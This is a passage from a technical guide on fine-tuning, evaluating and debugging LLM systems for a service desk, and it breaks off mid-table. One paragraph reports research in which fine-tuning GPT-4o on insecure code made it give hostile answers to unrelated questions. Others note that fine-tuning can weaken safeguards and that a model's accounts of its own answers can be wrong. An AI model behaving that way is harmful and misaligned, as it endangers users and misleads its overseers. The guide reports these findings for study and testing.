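A planned list covers only the failures someone thought of, and the guesses behind it can be wrong. Ibrahim and Zaki, for example, guessed wrong about Jev and Indian English.

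Clustering can find groups that nobody listed in advance. A program converts each message into a set of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar content lie close together, and then groups the neighbours. Slice discovery algorithms also take into account whether the model was wrong, so they find groups of similar messages that are often misrouted. *Domino* (2022) formally defines a slice discovery method as one that takes labelled data and a trained model and returns functions that decide whether an item belongs to a slice. A person then reads the messages in each group and describes what they have in common.

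That description may be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people reach correct conclusions this way. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photos on which an image-recognition model did badly, and asked them to describe where it failed. They then collected photos matching each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points below its average. Descriptions were correct 73% of the time with groups from Domino, 49% with groups from another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and 35% with random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

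Groups that looked convincing were no more reliable. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted the student's description, 60% of descriptions were correct, about the same as the 61% for the two algorithms' groups overall. All three students who saw the same group agreed on what it showed in only a quarter of cases. The study is small and used an older image model, but the problem follows from how the algorithms work. Because they look for errors, they may select only the failures from a kind of input that the model mostly handles well. If A misroutes 10 of 100 messages that contain an order number, an algorithm may show the company just those ten, and a reader will wrongly conclude that order numbers confuse the model.

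The remedy is to gather all the messages that fit the description, including those the model got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that collects every example matching a criterion written in ordinary language.

It is also hard to tell which discovery method is best. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a common measure, the share of a discovered slice's top ten items that belong to a known weak group. A high score shows that a method can recover known failures, but users need it to find unknown ones. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that there is no standard evaluation and no complete list of real slices to compare against. It also found that fixing one slice improved others that shared some of its features, so a model may have far fewer separate faults than weak slices.

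Language models can write the hypotheses too. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a model names the first major mistake in each wrong answer, and the names are then grouped into categories. Models can also invent new test cases. Lee and Kahng studied people writing moderation rules for an LLM. When people used a tool that suggested examples, 51.9% of the cases they collected exposed a failure, compared with 26.7% without the tool. Their finished rules also matched their judgements better. On 20 held-out comments, the F1 score, which balances missed violations against false alarms, was 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 without it. This is better evidence of practical help than a benchmark score, though the tool also suggested changes to the rules, which may account for part of the improvement in F1.

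### Sorting errors into types

Measuring errors on a slice of the data, such as Spanish messages, shows where a model fails. Developers also need to know the type of error to choose a fix. If the model misroutes Spanish messages because it misses a second request, a better prompt may help. If it misinterprets regional words for the company's products, a glossary might help.

Error types should come from the observed errors. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), three people described what went wrong in 200 failed runs before seeing the researchers' list of types. Their descriptions showed how much the list had missed. Once the types are chosen, two people should label the same errors independently and calculate their agreement before discussing any differences.

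Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when one type is common. Suppose two staff members sort 100 of A's errors into "misread the message" and "message too vague". Each uses the first label 80 times, and they agree on 86 errors. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far they exceed chance, as a share of the most they could exceed it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

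Here κ is (0.86 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.56. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

How closely labellers agree varies greatly with what they are labelling. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), pairs of people sorted 705 reports of technical faults after a practice round, and their agreement exceeded 0.92. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled agents' mistakes on reasoning tasks using 17 types. They agreed on 86.8% of decisions, but κ was only 0.472. When agreement is this weak, a rise in one type's share from 20% to 25% may only reflect who did the labelling.

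### AI models as error labellers

Labelling errors by hand is slow, so many researchers use a language model instead. In *AlphaDiana*, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with two human labellers about as well as they agreed with each other, with an average κ of 0.538.

Beesetty's first results were much worse. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the twelve models' wrong answers by type of failure, including one in which the model noticed an important detail and then dropped or misused it. Native speakers checked 179 transcripts. They agreed with Claude almost perfectly on whether the answer was right (κ = 0.932), but barely more than chance on whether this type of failure had occurred (κ = 0.093). A labeller that marks answers correctly may therefore still be useless for explaining why they are wrong.

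People could apply the category fairly consistently. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at κ = 0.659, excluding cases they called unclear. The main problem was the prompt, which gave Claude a broader definition than the people had received. When Claude received the exact instructions given to the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636.

The order in which the software checked for failure types also affected the results. Half of the failures showed signs of more than one type, but the software labelled each failure only with the first type that fitted. Depending on the order, the dropped-detail type accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of failures. Swapping two checks changed the most common type for eleven of the twelve models.

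The service desk can avoid this by allowing several labels per error. It should also give the labelling model the same written definitions as its staff, compare the model's labels with theirs on about 100 errors, and look for a pattern in the disagreements. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) takes a similar approach with faulty code, choosing among AI labellers by how closely they match two experts' labels on a sample. The service desk's sample needs to include Spanish messages, since a labeller that works well in English may do worse in Spanish, as model A does.

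## Choosing a base model to fine-tune

Model A misroutes 40 of the 100 Spanish test messages. If better instructions don't fix this, the service desk can fine-tune a model on past messages its staff have labelled. To choose a base model, the desk needs some facts that mattered much less when it was comparing finished models, such as how long the developer trained each base model and which earlier versions are public.

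### When a prompt is enough

Before fine-tuning, a company should try a better prompt with ten or so labelled examples, because it takes only a few hours to write and a minute to undo. Prompts are also the better place for facts that change, such as refund rules, because a fine-tuned model would need retraining after each change. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the same mistakes persist and the company has hundreds of labelled examples, or when a long prompt makes every call expensive.

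Suppose the best prompt routes 85% of messages correctly and a fine-tuned model would route 90%. Fine-tuning then avoids 50 errors per 1,000 messages, which saves €200 if each error costs €4. If fine-tuning costs €10,000 and running costs stay the same, the company recovers that money after 50,000 messages. At 2,000 messages a month, that would take more than two years, and by then a newer model might do as well with only a prompt.

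### Facts to collect about each candidate

| Fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Amount and mix of training data | Shows whether the model has seen much of the language or subject, and whether long training may have made it fragile |
| Available checkpoints (copies saved during training) | An earlier copy may be easier to adapt |
| Tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens | Affects cost and speed, especially outside English |
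| Prompt format | Training examples must use the same format as the finished product |
| Post-training already applied | Further training can weaken the behaviour it taught |
| Licence | May restrict commercial use or the release of altered versions |
| Hardware needs | Decide whether the company can train and run the model at all |
| What a fine-tuning service exposes | Decides which settings the company can change and which faults it can see |

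Licences and access rules are worth checking early. They were the most common topic for text-only models in the Hugging Face discussions that Liu and colleagues labelled, making up 28.3% of the topics raised. Meta's Llama models caused particular trouble.

A tokenizer built mostly from English text may split one Finnish word into several tokens, which makes each message slower and more expensive to process. A company can measure this by running 1,000 of its own messages through each candidate's tokenizer and counting the tokens. Average log-probabilities per token can't be compared between models with different tokenizers. To compare such models fairly, evaluators can add up each model's log-probabilities over the same passage and divide by the number of characters.

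Memory is often the tightest limit. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB to run at two bytes per weight. Ordinary fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer also stores the adjustment to each weight and running averages of past adjustments. That makes 128 GB before counting activations. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs far less because it leaves the original weights W alone and trains only two thin matrices, B and A:

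W′ = W + BA

For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA with rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that users mostly fine-tune smaller models and consider it technically difficult.

### Longer training can make a model harder to adapt

Training a model on more data usually improves it, but can also make it a worse starting point for fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Before fine-tuning, the later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning on a set of conversations, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2% lower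 on the science questions in ARC. Overall, it performed no better than a checkpoint trained on half as much data.

The researchers call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the loss was only 2% or 3%. They argue that it happens because long training makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the longer-trained ones lost more of their ability to predict text. Extra training therefore improves the base model but also increases the damage from fine-tuning, and past some point the damage grows faster than the improvement.

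The decline did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion training tokens. It began in the smaller model at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger one had reached only about 430. If the decline depends on this ratio, which the study did not establish, the larger model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same point. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, so the question matters for small models that companies use.

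All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one training run, in which the developer gradually lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the damage from fine-tuning to that reduction, not to the number of training tokens alone. Its best evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B, whose developer kept the learning rate constant for most of the training and lowered it at the end. The damage rose suddenly at the point where the rate began to fall.

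The falling learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues also trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, lowering the rate to zero in every one, and the longer-trained models were still more fragile. When they used the best fine-tuning rate for each of six tasks, longer pretraining of the 30-million-parameter models still eventually hurt general text prediction after fine-tuning on four of the tasks, and performance on the fine-tuning task itself for two. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) likewise found that longer training did not consistently make language models more stable under fine-tuning.

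A fine-tuner can reduce the damage by using a low learning rate. When Rofin and colleagues trained four models of about 1 billion parameters each to the same error on the new data, lower rates preserved more of the models' general skills. The researchers recommend the lowest rate that doesn't hurt performance on the new task. Fine-tuners can't follow this advice if the service they use hides the learning rate.

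Mixing general text into the new training data, known as replay, also helps. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that replay, or a gradual switch from old data to new, reduced the overtraining effect on OLMo-1B. Replay can also improve the new skill. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) used it with models from the Llama 3 family and raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by 2% on questions in Basque. If a fifth of the training steps use general text, the run takes 1.25 times as long.

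The mix of data a base model was trained on helps predict when replay is worthwhile. In Kotha and Liang's experiments with small models, replay helped most when the original training included none of the target data, and it no longer helped when the original training included three-quarters of that data. A company that wants a Basque model therefore has a reason to ask how much Basque the base model was trained on.

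Earlier checkpoints could be even more useful. Kotha and Liang compared ordinary fine-tuning with a single continuous run that introduced the new data as the learning rate fell. Ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 2.8 to 9.9 times as much of that data to match the continuous run. The models had only 150 million parameters, so the gain may differ at normal sizes. Kotha and Liang ask developers to publish the checkpoint from just before the learning rate falls, along with the training program's internal state.

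Developers can also train a base model to forget less when it is fine-tuned. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-2-1B a short extra phase of training to make it less sensitive to changes in its weights. The model then forgot 31% less when they trained it on mathematics. Ordinary benchmark scores for the base model would not reveal this advantage.

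### Predicting the result from a small trial

Base models' scores before fine-tuning only weakly predict their scores afterwards. *A Large-Scale Chinese Knowledge Graph-Text Alignment Dataset for Benchmarking Knowledge-Grounded LLMs* (2025) compared eight base models and found that fine-tuning narrowed the gaps between them, with some of the weaker models gaining more.

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025), Zeng, Hui and colleagues made 50 variants of a model with 1 billion parameters and tried to predict which of any two would do better after fine-tuning. Predictions based on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, were right only 31% to 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. Predictions based on a test of answering questions from supplied documents, with five worked examples in the prompt, were right 68% to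 72% of the time. Combining five indicators raised this to 73% to 75%. The combination was right about 90% of the time for the most different pairs, but close to chance for the most similar ones.

Perplexity did so badly partly because some of these variants had learned to fill gaps in a text instead of predicting the next token, which can hurt perplexity but help later fine-tuning. Perplexity may do better among models trained in the same way. Still, the result supports Cursor's decision not to choose the model that best predicted its private code.

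A small trial run on each candidate gives more direct evidence. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, showed that error often falls slowly over the first examples and only later follows a predictable curve. A later method, LensLLM, describes the error after training on D examples as

L(D) = B / (F + D^β) + E

E is the error that would remain with unlimited data, F reflects what the model had learned before fine-tuning, and B and β describe how it learns during fine-tuning. Suppose two models both have β = 0.5. Model P has B = 20, F = 20 and E = 0.9, and model Q has B = 30, F = 10 and E = 0.5. After 100 examples, P has the lower error, at 1.57 against 2.00. After 10,000, Q has the lower error, at 0.77 against 1.07. If the company ran a trial at only one small size, it would choose the wrong model, so it should use at least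 three sizes and compare how fast each model improves.

*LENSLLM* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to choose among 14 models on three datasets. The third column of the table gives the chosen model's score, on a scale from 0% for the worst candidate to 100% for the best.

| Basis for choosing | Correlation with final results | Quality of the chosen model | Cost compared with fully tuning all 14 |
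|---|---|---|---|
| Scores before fine-tuning | −0.53 to 0.06 | 82% to 84% | Not reported |
| Fine-tuning on part of the data | 0.71 to 0.78 | 80% to 85% | 26% to 36% |
| LensLLM | 0.78 to 0.86 | 88% to 91% | 12% to 23% |

Small trials had much higher correlations than untuned scores, but the models chosen using simple trials on part of the data were hardly better than those chosen using untuned scores. Fitting the curve led to better choices. The candidates were small, older models such as GPT-2, so the figures may not apply to current models.

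Once a company has chosen a base model, it can use short trials to compare datasets and settings. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicted a run's final score from measurements of its first 100 training steps, which took about eight minutes, and facts about the data, such as the share of near-duplicates. On 370 held-out runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 95.1% of predictions were within 3 percentage points of the final MMLU score, compared with 32.8% when extrapolating from the early error alone.

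The predictor also helped researchers repair a bad run by attributing its predicted failure to unstable training and poor data. After they lowered the learning rate and removed near-duplicates and unusual examples, the model's score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%.

However, each new base model needs its own predictor. Training the original took about 3,900 GPU-hours, from over 1,300 complete runs at roughly three GPU-hours each. In the paper's example, the predictor saves 11.3 GPU-hours for every ten candidate runs, so it would take about 3,500 candidates to save as much compute as the training used. That could suit a company that constantly fine-tunes the same model. Others can still use the checks for duplicates and an unstable start.

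Early signs are less reliable across a wider range of projects. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting programs and 11 language models on the first 20% of each of 682 public training runs. The best language models predicted smooth error curves well, but no method reliably identified runs that would later fail.

Developers can save money by comparing training sets on a smaller model from the same family as the one they plan to fine-tune. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), rankings of training sets on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a correlation of 0.82 with rankings on the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family. Relying on tests from a different family is riskier. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000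 models and found that some effects of training data held for every base model while others varied substantially.

### What fine-tuning can break

Fine-tuning often makes a model lose some of the skills that the new data don't exercise. In Rofin and colleagues' main experiment, all four models lost some general ability when they learned to follow instructions. The service desk's routing model doesn't need to write poetry, but the service desk might suffer if the model gets worse at reading Finnish.

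Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the new data look harmless. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards, increased social biases or led to more invented facts. A company therefore can't assume that a base model's published safety results apply to its fine-tuned version.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Because the researchers chose the questions, the 20% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the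 training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, which suggests that the apparent intent mattered more than the code. A company that trains on old customer-service replies should therefore check for ones in which staff misled customers, and should test the tuned model on unrelated subjects.

Calibration can get worse, as GPT-4's did after post-training, or better, as in Duan and colleagues' Qwen model. Either way, the error rate at a confidence threshold chosen for the old model is no longer known, and the company has to measure it again.

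Compressing the tuned model can further reduce its abilities. Watts and colleagues' more robust version of OLMo-2-1B also lost 40% less ability when they stored each weight in four bits. Final tests should use the compressed version that customers will get.

### Closed service, open weights or full release

| What a fine-tuner can learn or do | Closed fine-tuning service | Open weights | Full release |
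|---|---|---|---|
| See the original training data | No, at most a summary | Usually only a summary | Yes |
| Start from an earlier checkpoint | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Set the learning rate and training method | Only as far as the service allows | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect weights and activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replay the original data | Only with a substitute | Only with a substitute | Yes |
| Keep using the same version if the developer withdraws it | Usually not | Yes, within the licence | Yes, within the licence |

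Fine-tuning through a closed service is the easiest option because a company needs no hardware of its own and little expertise. Before choosing one, the company should ask whether it can set the learning rate, see the error on held-out data during training, and keep the tuned model when the provider retires the base model.

With open weights, the company can control how it fine-tunes the model, but it has to guess what data the model was originally trained on. Kotha and Liang had to replay a public web dataset in their Basque experiment because Meta had not released Llama's training data. This worked, but nobody outside Meta can tell how closely the public dataset resembled the data Meta used.

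The Olmo family is the best-known full release, with weights, data, code and checkpoints all public. Springer and colleagues could study overtraining in a real model only because such checkpoints existed. A fine-tuner can use purpose-built tools to search the training data, count the examples in its own language, and check whether the data contains its test questions. But a fully released model isn't necessarily good at the company's task. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which was released with its weights but not its training data.

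### A selection procedure and what it costs

The costs below assume LoRA, models of about 7 billion parameters and a price of €3 per GPU-hour.

1. Build the test suite before training anything. One part covers the new task. The other covers whatever must not get worse: general skills, important slices, calibration, refusals of harmful requests and behaviour on unrelated subjects. Two people labelling 1,000 messages at a minute each need about 33 hours.
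2. Rule out candidates on licence, language, memory and prompt format. This takes about a day of reading for six models, plus a lawyer's time.
3. Run the whole suite on the remaining candidates with the best available prompt. For short messages this usually costs a few euros per model. If one is good enough, stop here.
4. Run a pilot on the best three, using three amounts of data and three learning rates. That makes 27 runs. A full run took Luo and colleagues about three GPU-hours, so runs no longer than theirs should cost less than €250 in total.
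5. Fine-tune the best one or two on all the training data and repeat the whole suite. This costs tens of euros in computing, and perhaps two days for people to read the answers that changed. Reject a model that gains on the new task but fails a limit set in step 1.
6. Save a record of the model's ancestry. A training program can write most of it automatically, so it takes an hour or so to set up.

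Staff time costs far more than computing at this scale, so skipping the pilot saves little. For much larger models, computing accounts for more of the cost, and it makes sense to try fewer settings.

The ancestry record should identify the exact base model and checkpoint, its licence, tokenizer and prompt format. It should also list each dataset and its version, any model that generated training examples, the training code and settings, any later compression, and the test results before and after. If the base model was itself fine-tuned from another model, the record should go back to the original.

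If a flaw turns up in a base model, this record lets the company find every product built on it. The record can also improve later decisions. Zhao and colleagues found that showing a forecaster related past runs cut its error on smooth training curves by 39%, and they advise storing runs with their configuration, code and lineage. Failed runs belong in the archive too, since they can help the next team avoid the same mistake.

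## Finding the cause of a fault in a system built on a model

A wrong answer can come from parts of the system other than the model. Besides the model, the service desk's system has a prompt, a search that adds pages from the staff handbook, a tool that looks up the customer's order, and code that connects them. It also depends on a host, the company whose computers run the model. A fault in any of these can look like a weakness in the model, but fine-tuning won't repair it. Faults that start in the model's training need other methods.

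### Changing one part at a time

1. Reproduce the fault. Collect several inputs that failed and run each one several times, because answers vary between runs.
2. Fix the version and settings. Keep the model version, temperature, reasoning effort, prompt and code the same in every run, and reuse the stored results of any tool calls.
3. Read the trace, the step-by-step record of the run. Work back from the wrong answer to the first step that looks wrong.
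4. Change one part and leave the rest alone. The candidates are the prompt, the retrieved documents, the tools, the model and the host. Start with whichever looks most suspicious in the trace.
5. Put the suspected cause into a run that worked. If the fault appears there too, the evidence is much stronger.
6. Repair the fault, then rerun the failed inputs and a random sample of others. Add the failed inputs to the test set, as in Lee and Kahng's tool.

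Rare faults need many runs. If a fault appears in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A developer needs 9 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in 30% of runs, and 299 runs for one that appears in 1%. Checking a repair takes as many runs as finding the fault. Three clean runs are weak evidence that a repair has fixed a fault that used to appear in 30% of runs, because an unrepaired fault would fail to appear in three runs 34% of the time.

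Suppose the service desk's staff notice that refund requests for cancelled orders are going to Sales instead of Billing. They run 20 of these messages five times each, with their original settings, and get the wrong team in 88 of the 100 runs. The traces show that the search supplied a handbook page from 2023, when Sales still handled refunds. The staff then change one part at a time.

| Part changed | Wrong team, out of 100 runs |
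|---|---|
| Nothing | 88 |
| Last month's prompt | 86 |
| Current handbook page instead of the 2023 one | 6 |
| Order lookup switched off | 89 |
| Model B instead of model A | 61 |
| Model A from another host | 87 |

The old page probably caused the errors. Switching to model B also reduced them, perhaps because model B more often ignores an outdated page, but that doesn't mean model A was the cause. A team that tried other models first might have paid to switch and still had most of the errors.

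As a further check, the staff add the old page to refund messages that the system routed correctly the week before, and it now sends most of them to Sales. The staff then find in the logs that the search returned that page because a colleague rebuilt the search index on Monday and included the archive by mistake. Removing the archived pages fixes the fault for every topic, while adding a line about refunds to the prompt would have fixed it only for refunds.

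Replacing one part at a time can mislead when parts interact. If the old page causes errors only when the prompt also says "always follow the handbook", replacing either one removes the errors, so each appears to be the cause. If two parts each cause the fault independently, no single replacement removes it. A program can instead test every combination. Five parts with two versions each make 32 combinations, which take little compute to test on short messages.

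When many changes separate a working version from a broken one, developers can test the version in the middle to learn which half contains the harmful change, then repeat the process within that half. This finds one bad change among ten in at most four tests.

### What a trace has to record

| Record | A question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, host and time | Did all the failures come from one host? |
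| Prompt version, and the full text the model received | Did an empty field or a very long message garble the instructions? |
| All settings, including defaults | Did someone lower the reasoning effort? |
| Retrieved documents and their versions | Was the handbook page out of date? |
| Each tool call, with its inputs, result and any error | Did the order lookup fail and return nothing? |
| The model's raw output, and why it stopped | Did the model choose the right team and the code misread it? |
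| Version of the surrounding code | Did the fault begin with a software update? |
| What happened afterwards | Did staff move the message to another team? |

The full input matters because the prompt in the code is only a template, which the software fills in for each run. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, watched a developer work on an agent that played a video game. The agent misbehaved because the code had included hidden levels in the game description it sent to the agent. Rereading the instructions would not have revealed this. The same developer later wanted to return to a model from an earlier run but couldn't remember which one, and had to look it up on GitHub.

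Stored tool results make it safe to repeat a run. Without them, replaying a refund request might issue a second refund or use order data that has changed since the first run.

Traces also contain whatever customers wrote. The company can limit who reads them, mask names and delete traces after a set period, but each can hide the cause of a fault. If an unusual character in a customer's name breaks the prompt, masking the name removes the evidence. One compromise is to keep full traces longer only when a customer or staff member has reported a problem, and to tell customers about this policy.

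### What developers ask, and what their tools can answer

Liang and colleagues listed the questions developers have when they change a prompt inside software. They interviewed 16 developers, watched 8 work on their own projects for up to an hour, and surveyed 50, including those 8. This produced 50 questions. They then reviewed 72 tools to see which of the questions the tools could help answer. Of the tools, 45 came from research papers and 27 were commercial or in general use.

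No tool helped with 16 of the questions. The table shows some of the questions that matter most for finding faults.

| Question | Arises often | Help would be very useful | Any tool support |
|---|---|---|---|
| How representative are my test examples? | 90% | 90% | No |
| Which part of a change caused this behaviour? | 67% | 90% | No |
| Which part of a change made two versions behave differently? | 83% | 86% | No |
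| Which code does this part of the prompt depend on? | 91% | 83% | No |
| Which part of the input caused this behaviour? | 58% | 75% | No |
| Which examples does this version fail on? | 78% | 85% | Yes |
| Did the change make anything worse? | 78% | 87% | Yes |
| Which prompt version did this run use? | 68% | 83% | Yes |

These percentages overstate how common the needs are, because developers rated a question only if they had called the wider task frequent or helpful. For example, only 52% said they often had to understand their set of test examples, the task the first question belongs to.

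Tools could help with all five questions about what happened in a run, but with only four of the nine about why a prompt misbehaved. The exact figures are less informative than the pattern, which is that tools record the evidence but developers have to work out the cause themselves. Even where tools existed, most of the developers worked by hand. One kept a spreadsheet of every prompt change and its results, and said it would be "insane" to do this with 100 versions.

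The count of 16 could be slightly out of date. The researchers chose most of the tools in May 2025, and in October 2026 they added only those on OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer platforms. They judged tools by their papers and documentation and counted features that helped only indirectly, so the existing support may be weaker than it looks.

Testing can be almost pointless if developers can't find the cause of a bad result. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build or evaluate LLM products in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Seventeen had trouble turning test results into improvements. One said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is little help to someone who doesn't know what caused it. Another had a tester who found a chatbot patronising, and the cause could have been the prompt's tone, the chatbot's persona, the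 length of its replies or the order of its questions.

A third interviewee asked colleagues what they would do if only half of the product's answers were based on the documents it was given. The best reply was that they would "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product. Some teams gave up looking for the cause and rebuilt everything. One practitioner interviewed by Lee and Kahng spent two months adjusting prompts, then settled for the accuracy they had reached.

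Van der Maden and colleagues base their recommendations partly on the practices of teams that had made progress. They recommend that, before building each component, a team write down how it is most likely to fail, how the team would notice and what it could adjust. One interviewee linked every test to a specific requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had missed. They also recommend keeping a shared log of failures and repairs, and asking experts to explain why an answer is wrong instead of only marking it. One team reported that such records had saved it weeks.

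The third strategy is to change one variable at a time and note the date, the effect and whether the change was kept. The evidence for all three strategies is thin, since the researchers relied on what people told them and didn't measure whether the strategies worked. Their example for the third is a team that did the opposite and kept starting again. But the third strategy does show which part of a change caused a behaviour, which no tool in the other study could do, and it takes little effort to try.

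### Locating the failing step in an agent's run

Agents are harder to debug because an early mistake may not show until much later. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a wrong decision at step 7 of a coding task may surface only when the finished program fails its tests. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can read a failed run and find the step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first well-known benchmark for this, Who&When, which contains logs from 127 multi-agent systems.

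The goal is to find the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The newest scores come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight methods on 184 runs from Who&When and 300 from a larger successor, Who&When Pro. The table shows four of the methods, all using the language model GLM-5.2.

| Method | Exact step, Who&When | Within three steps, Who&When | Exact step, Who&When Pro |
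|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole run at once | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| Check each step in turn | 27.2% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Repeatedly halve the run | 31.5% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% |

DeFA first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what those errors affected, and looks for the correction that would have made the run succeed. In one example, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. The agent retrieved the right table at step 12, overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and answered five instead of six at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

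The "within three steps" column may matter most to a person debugging a run. Having a language model read the whole run at once does almost as well as DeFA on that measure, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it did slightly better. A developer willing to read seven steps may therefore not need DeFA. Identifying the kind of error is still much harder than locating it, and DeFA's best result at this on Who&When Pro was 41.0%.

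The 80.3% probably overstates how well these methods would do on ordinary failures. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, which its creators made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting an error. They kept only the runs that failed because of the injected error, according to *ReCast* (2026). This makes the labels more reliable than those based on someone's later judgement, but injected errors can be easier to recognise than ordinary ones.

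Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the two systems in that benchmark whose logs include the agent's reasoning, which together supply more than half of its text runs. A simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time, without comparing steps, found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. On the smaller of the two systems, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in only 56% to 59% of runs.

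Xu and Gao trained small models on the benchmark's labels. The models scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added more reasoning text after the error. The models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, a by-product of how the benchmark's creators injected errors. A company choosing a diagnostic tool should therefore ask whether the developer trained it on the same benchmark used to advertise it.

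On a third benchmark, AFTraj, a similar word-based classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of those that agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the agents' own. The two kinds of failure also came from different subjects, which may explain part of the difference. Still, DeFA's 52.7% on Who&When is probably the better guide to everyday debugging, because agents produced those failures on their own.

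Some failures also can't be attributed to a single cause. For example, two steps may each have been enough to make a run fail. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a benchmark that accepts more than one explanation of the cause.

Even an imperfect diagnosis can help. When Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's findings to a program that writes reusable instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual method. *AgenTracer* reports gains of 4.8% to 14.2% from feeding its diagnoses back to agent systems. *AgenTracer* built its training data partly by replaying failed runs with changes, and a developer can check any diagnosis in the same way, by correcting the suspected step, letting the agent continue from there several times, and seeing whether it now succeeds.

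### Asking the model why it went wrong

The quickest way to get an explanation of a model's behaviour is to ask the model. In Liang and colleagues' survey of developers, 73% of those who rated the question said it would help to know the model's stated reason for a behaviour, but only 29% often wanted to know it.

A model's explanation of its answer is another output, and it can be wrong for the same reasons as the answer. If the service desk asks model A why it sent a refund request to Sales, it may reply that the customer mentioned an order. The company can test this by rerunning the message without the word "order". If the message still goes to Sales, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Asking the model is a quick way to get ideas about what to change next, but its explanation shouldn't count as evidence until a rerun supports it.

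Some evidence also suggests that models' answers leave out information they have computed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) asked small open-weight models which step of an agent's run had failed. On one set of runs, Qwen 7B named the right step 14.3% of the time at best, while a simple classifier trained on its activations found it 47.6% of the time. The model hadn't produced these runs itself, and larger models may do better. But a poor explanation doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information.

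A model's explanation of its own output is least reliable when its earlier reasoning is no longer in its context. The model then has to infer its reasons from the visible conversation, and readers can't tell from the explanation alone whether it inferred them correctly.

### Faults in the service behind the model

When a fault lies with the model's host, a company can check all its own software without finding it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such bugs, which made some of Claude's answers worse from August 2025.

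| Bug | Began | What went wrong | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
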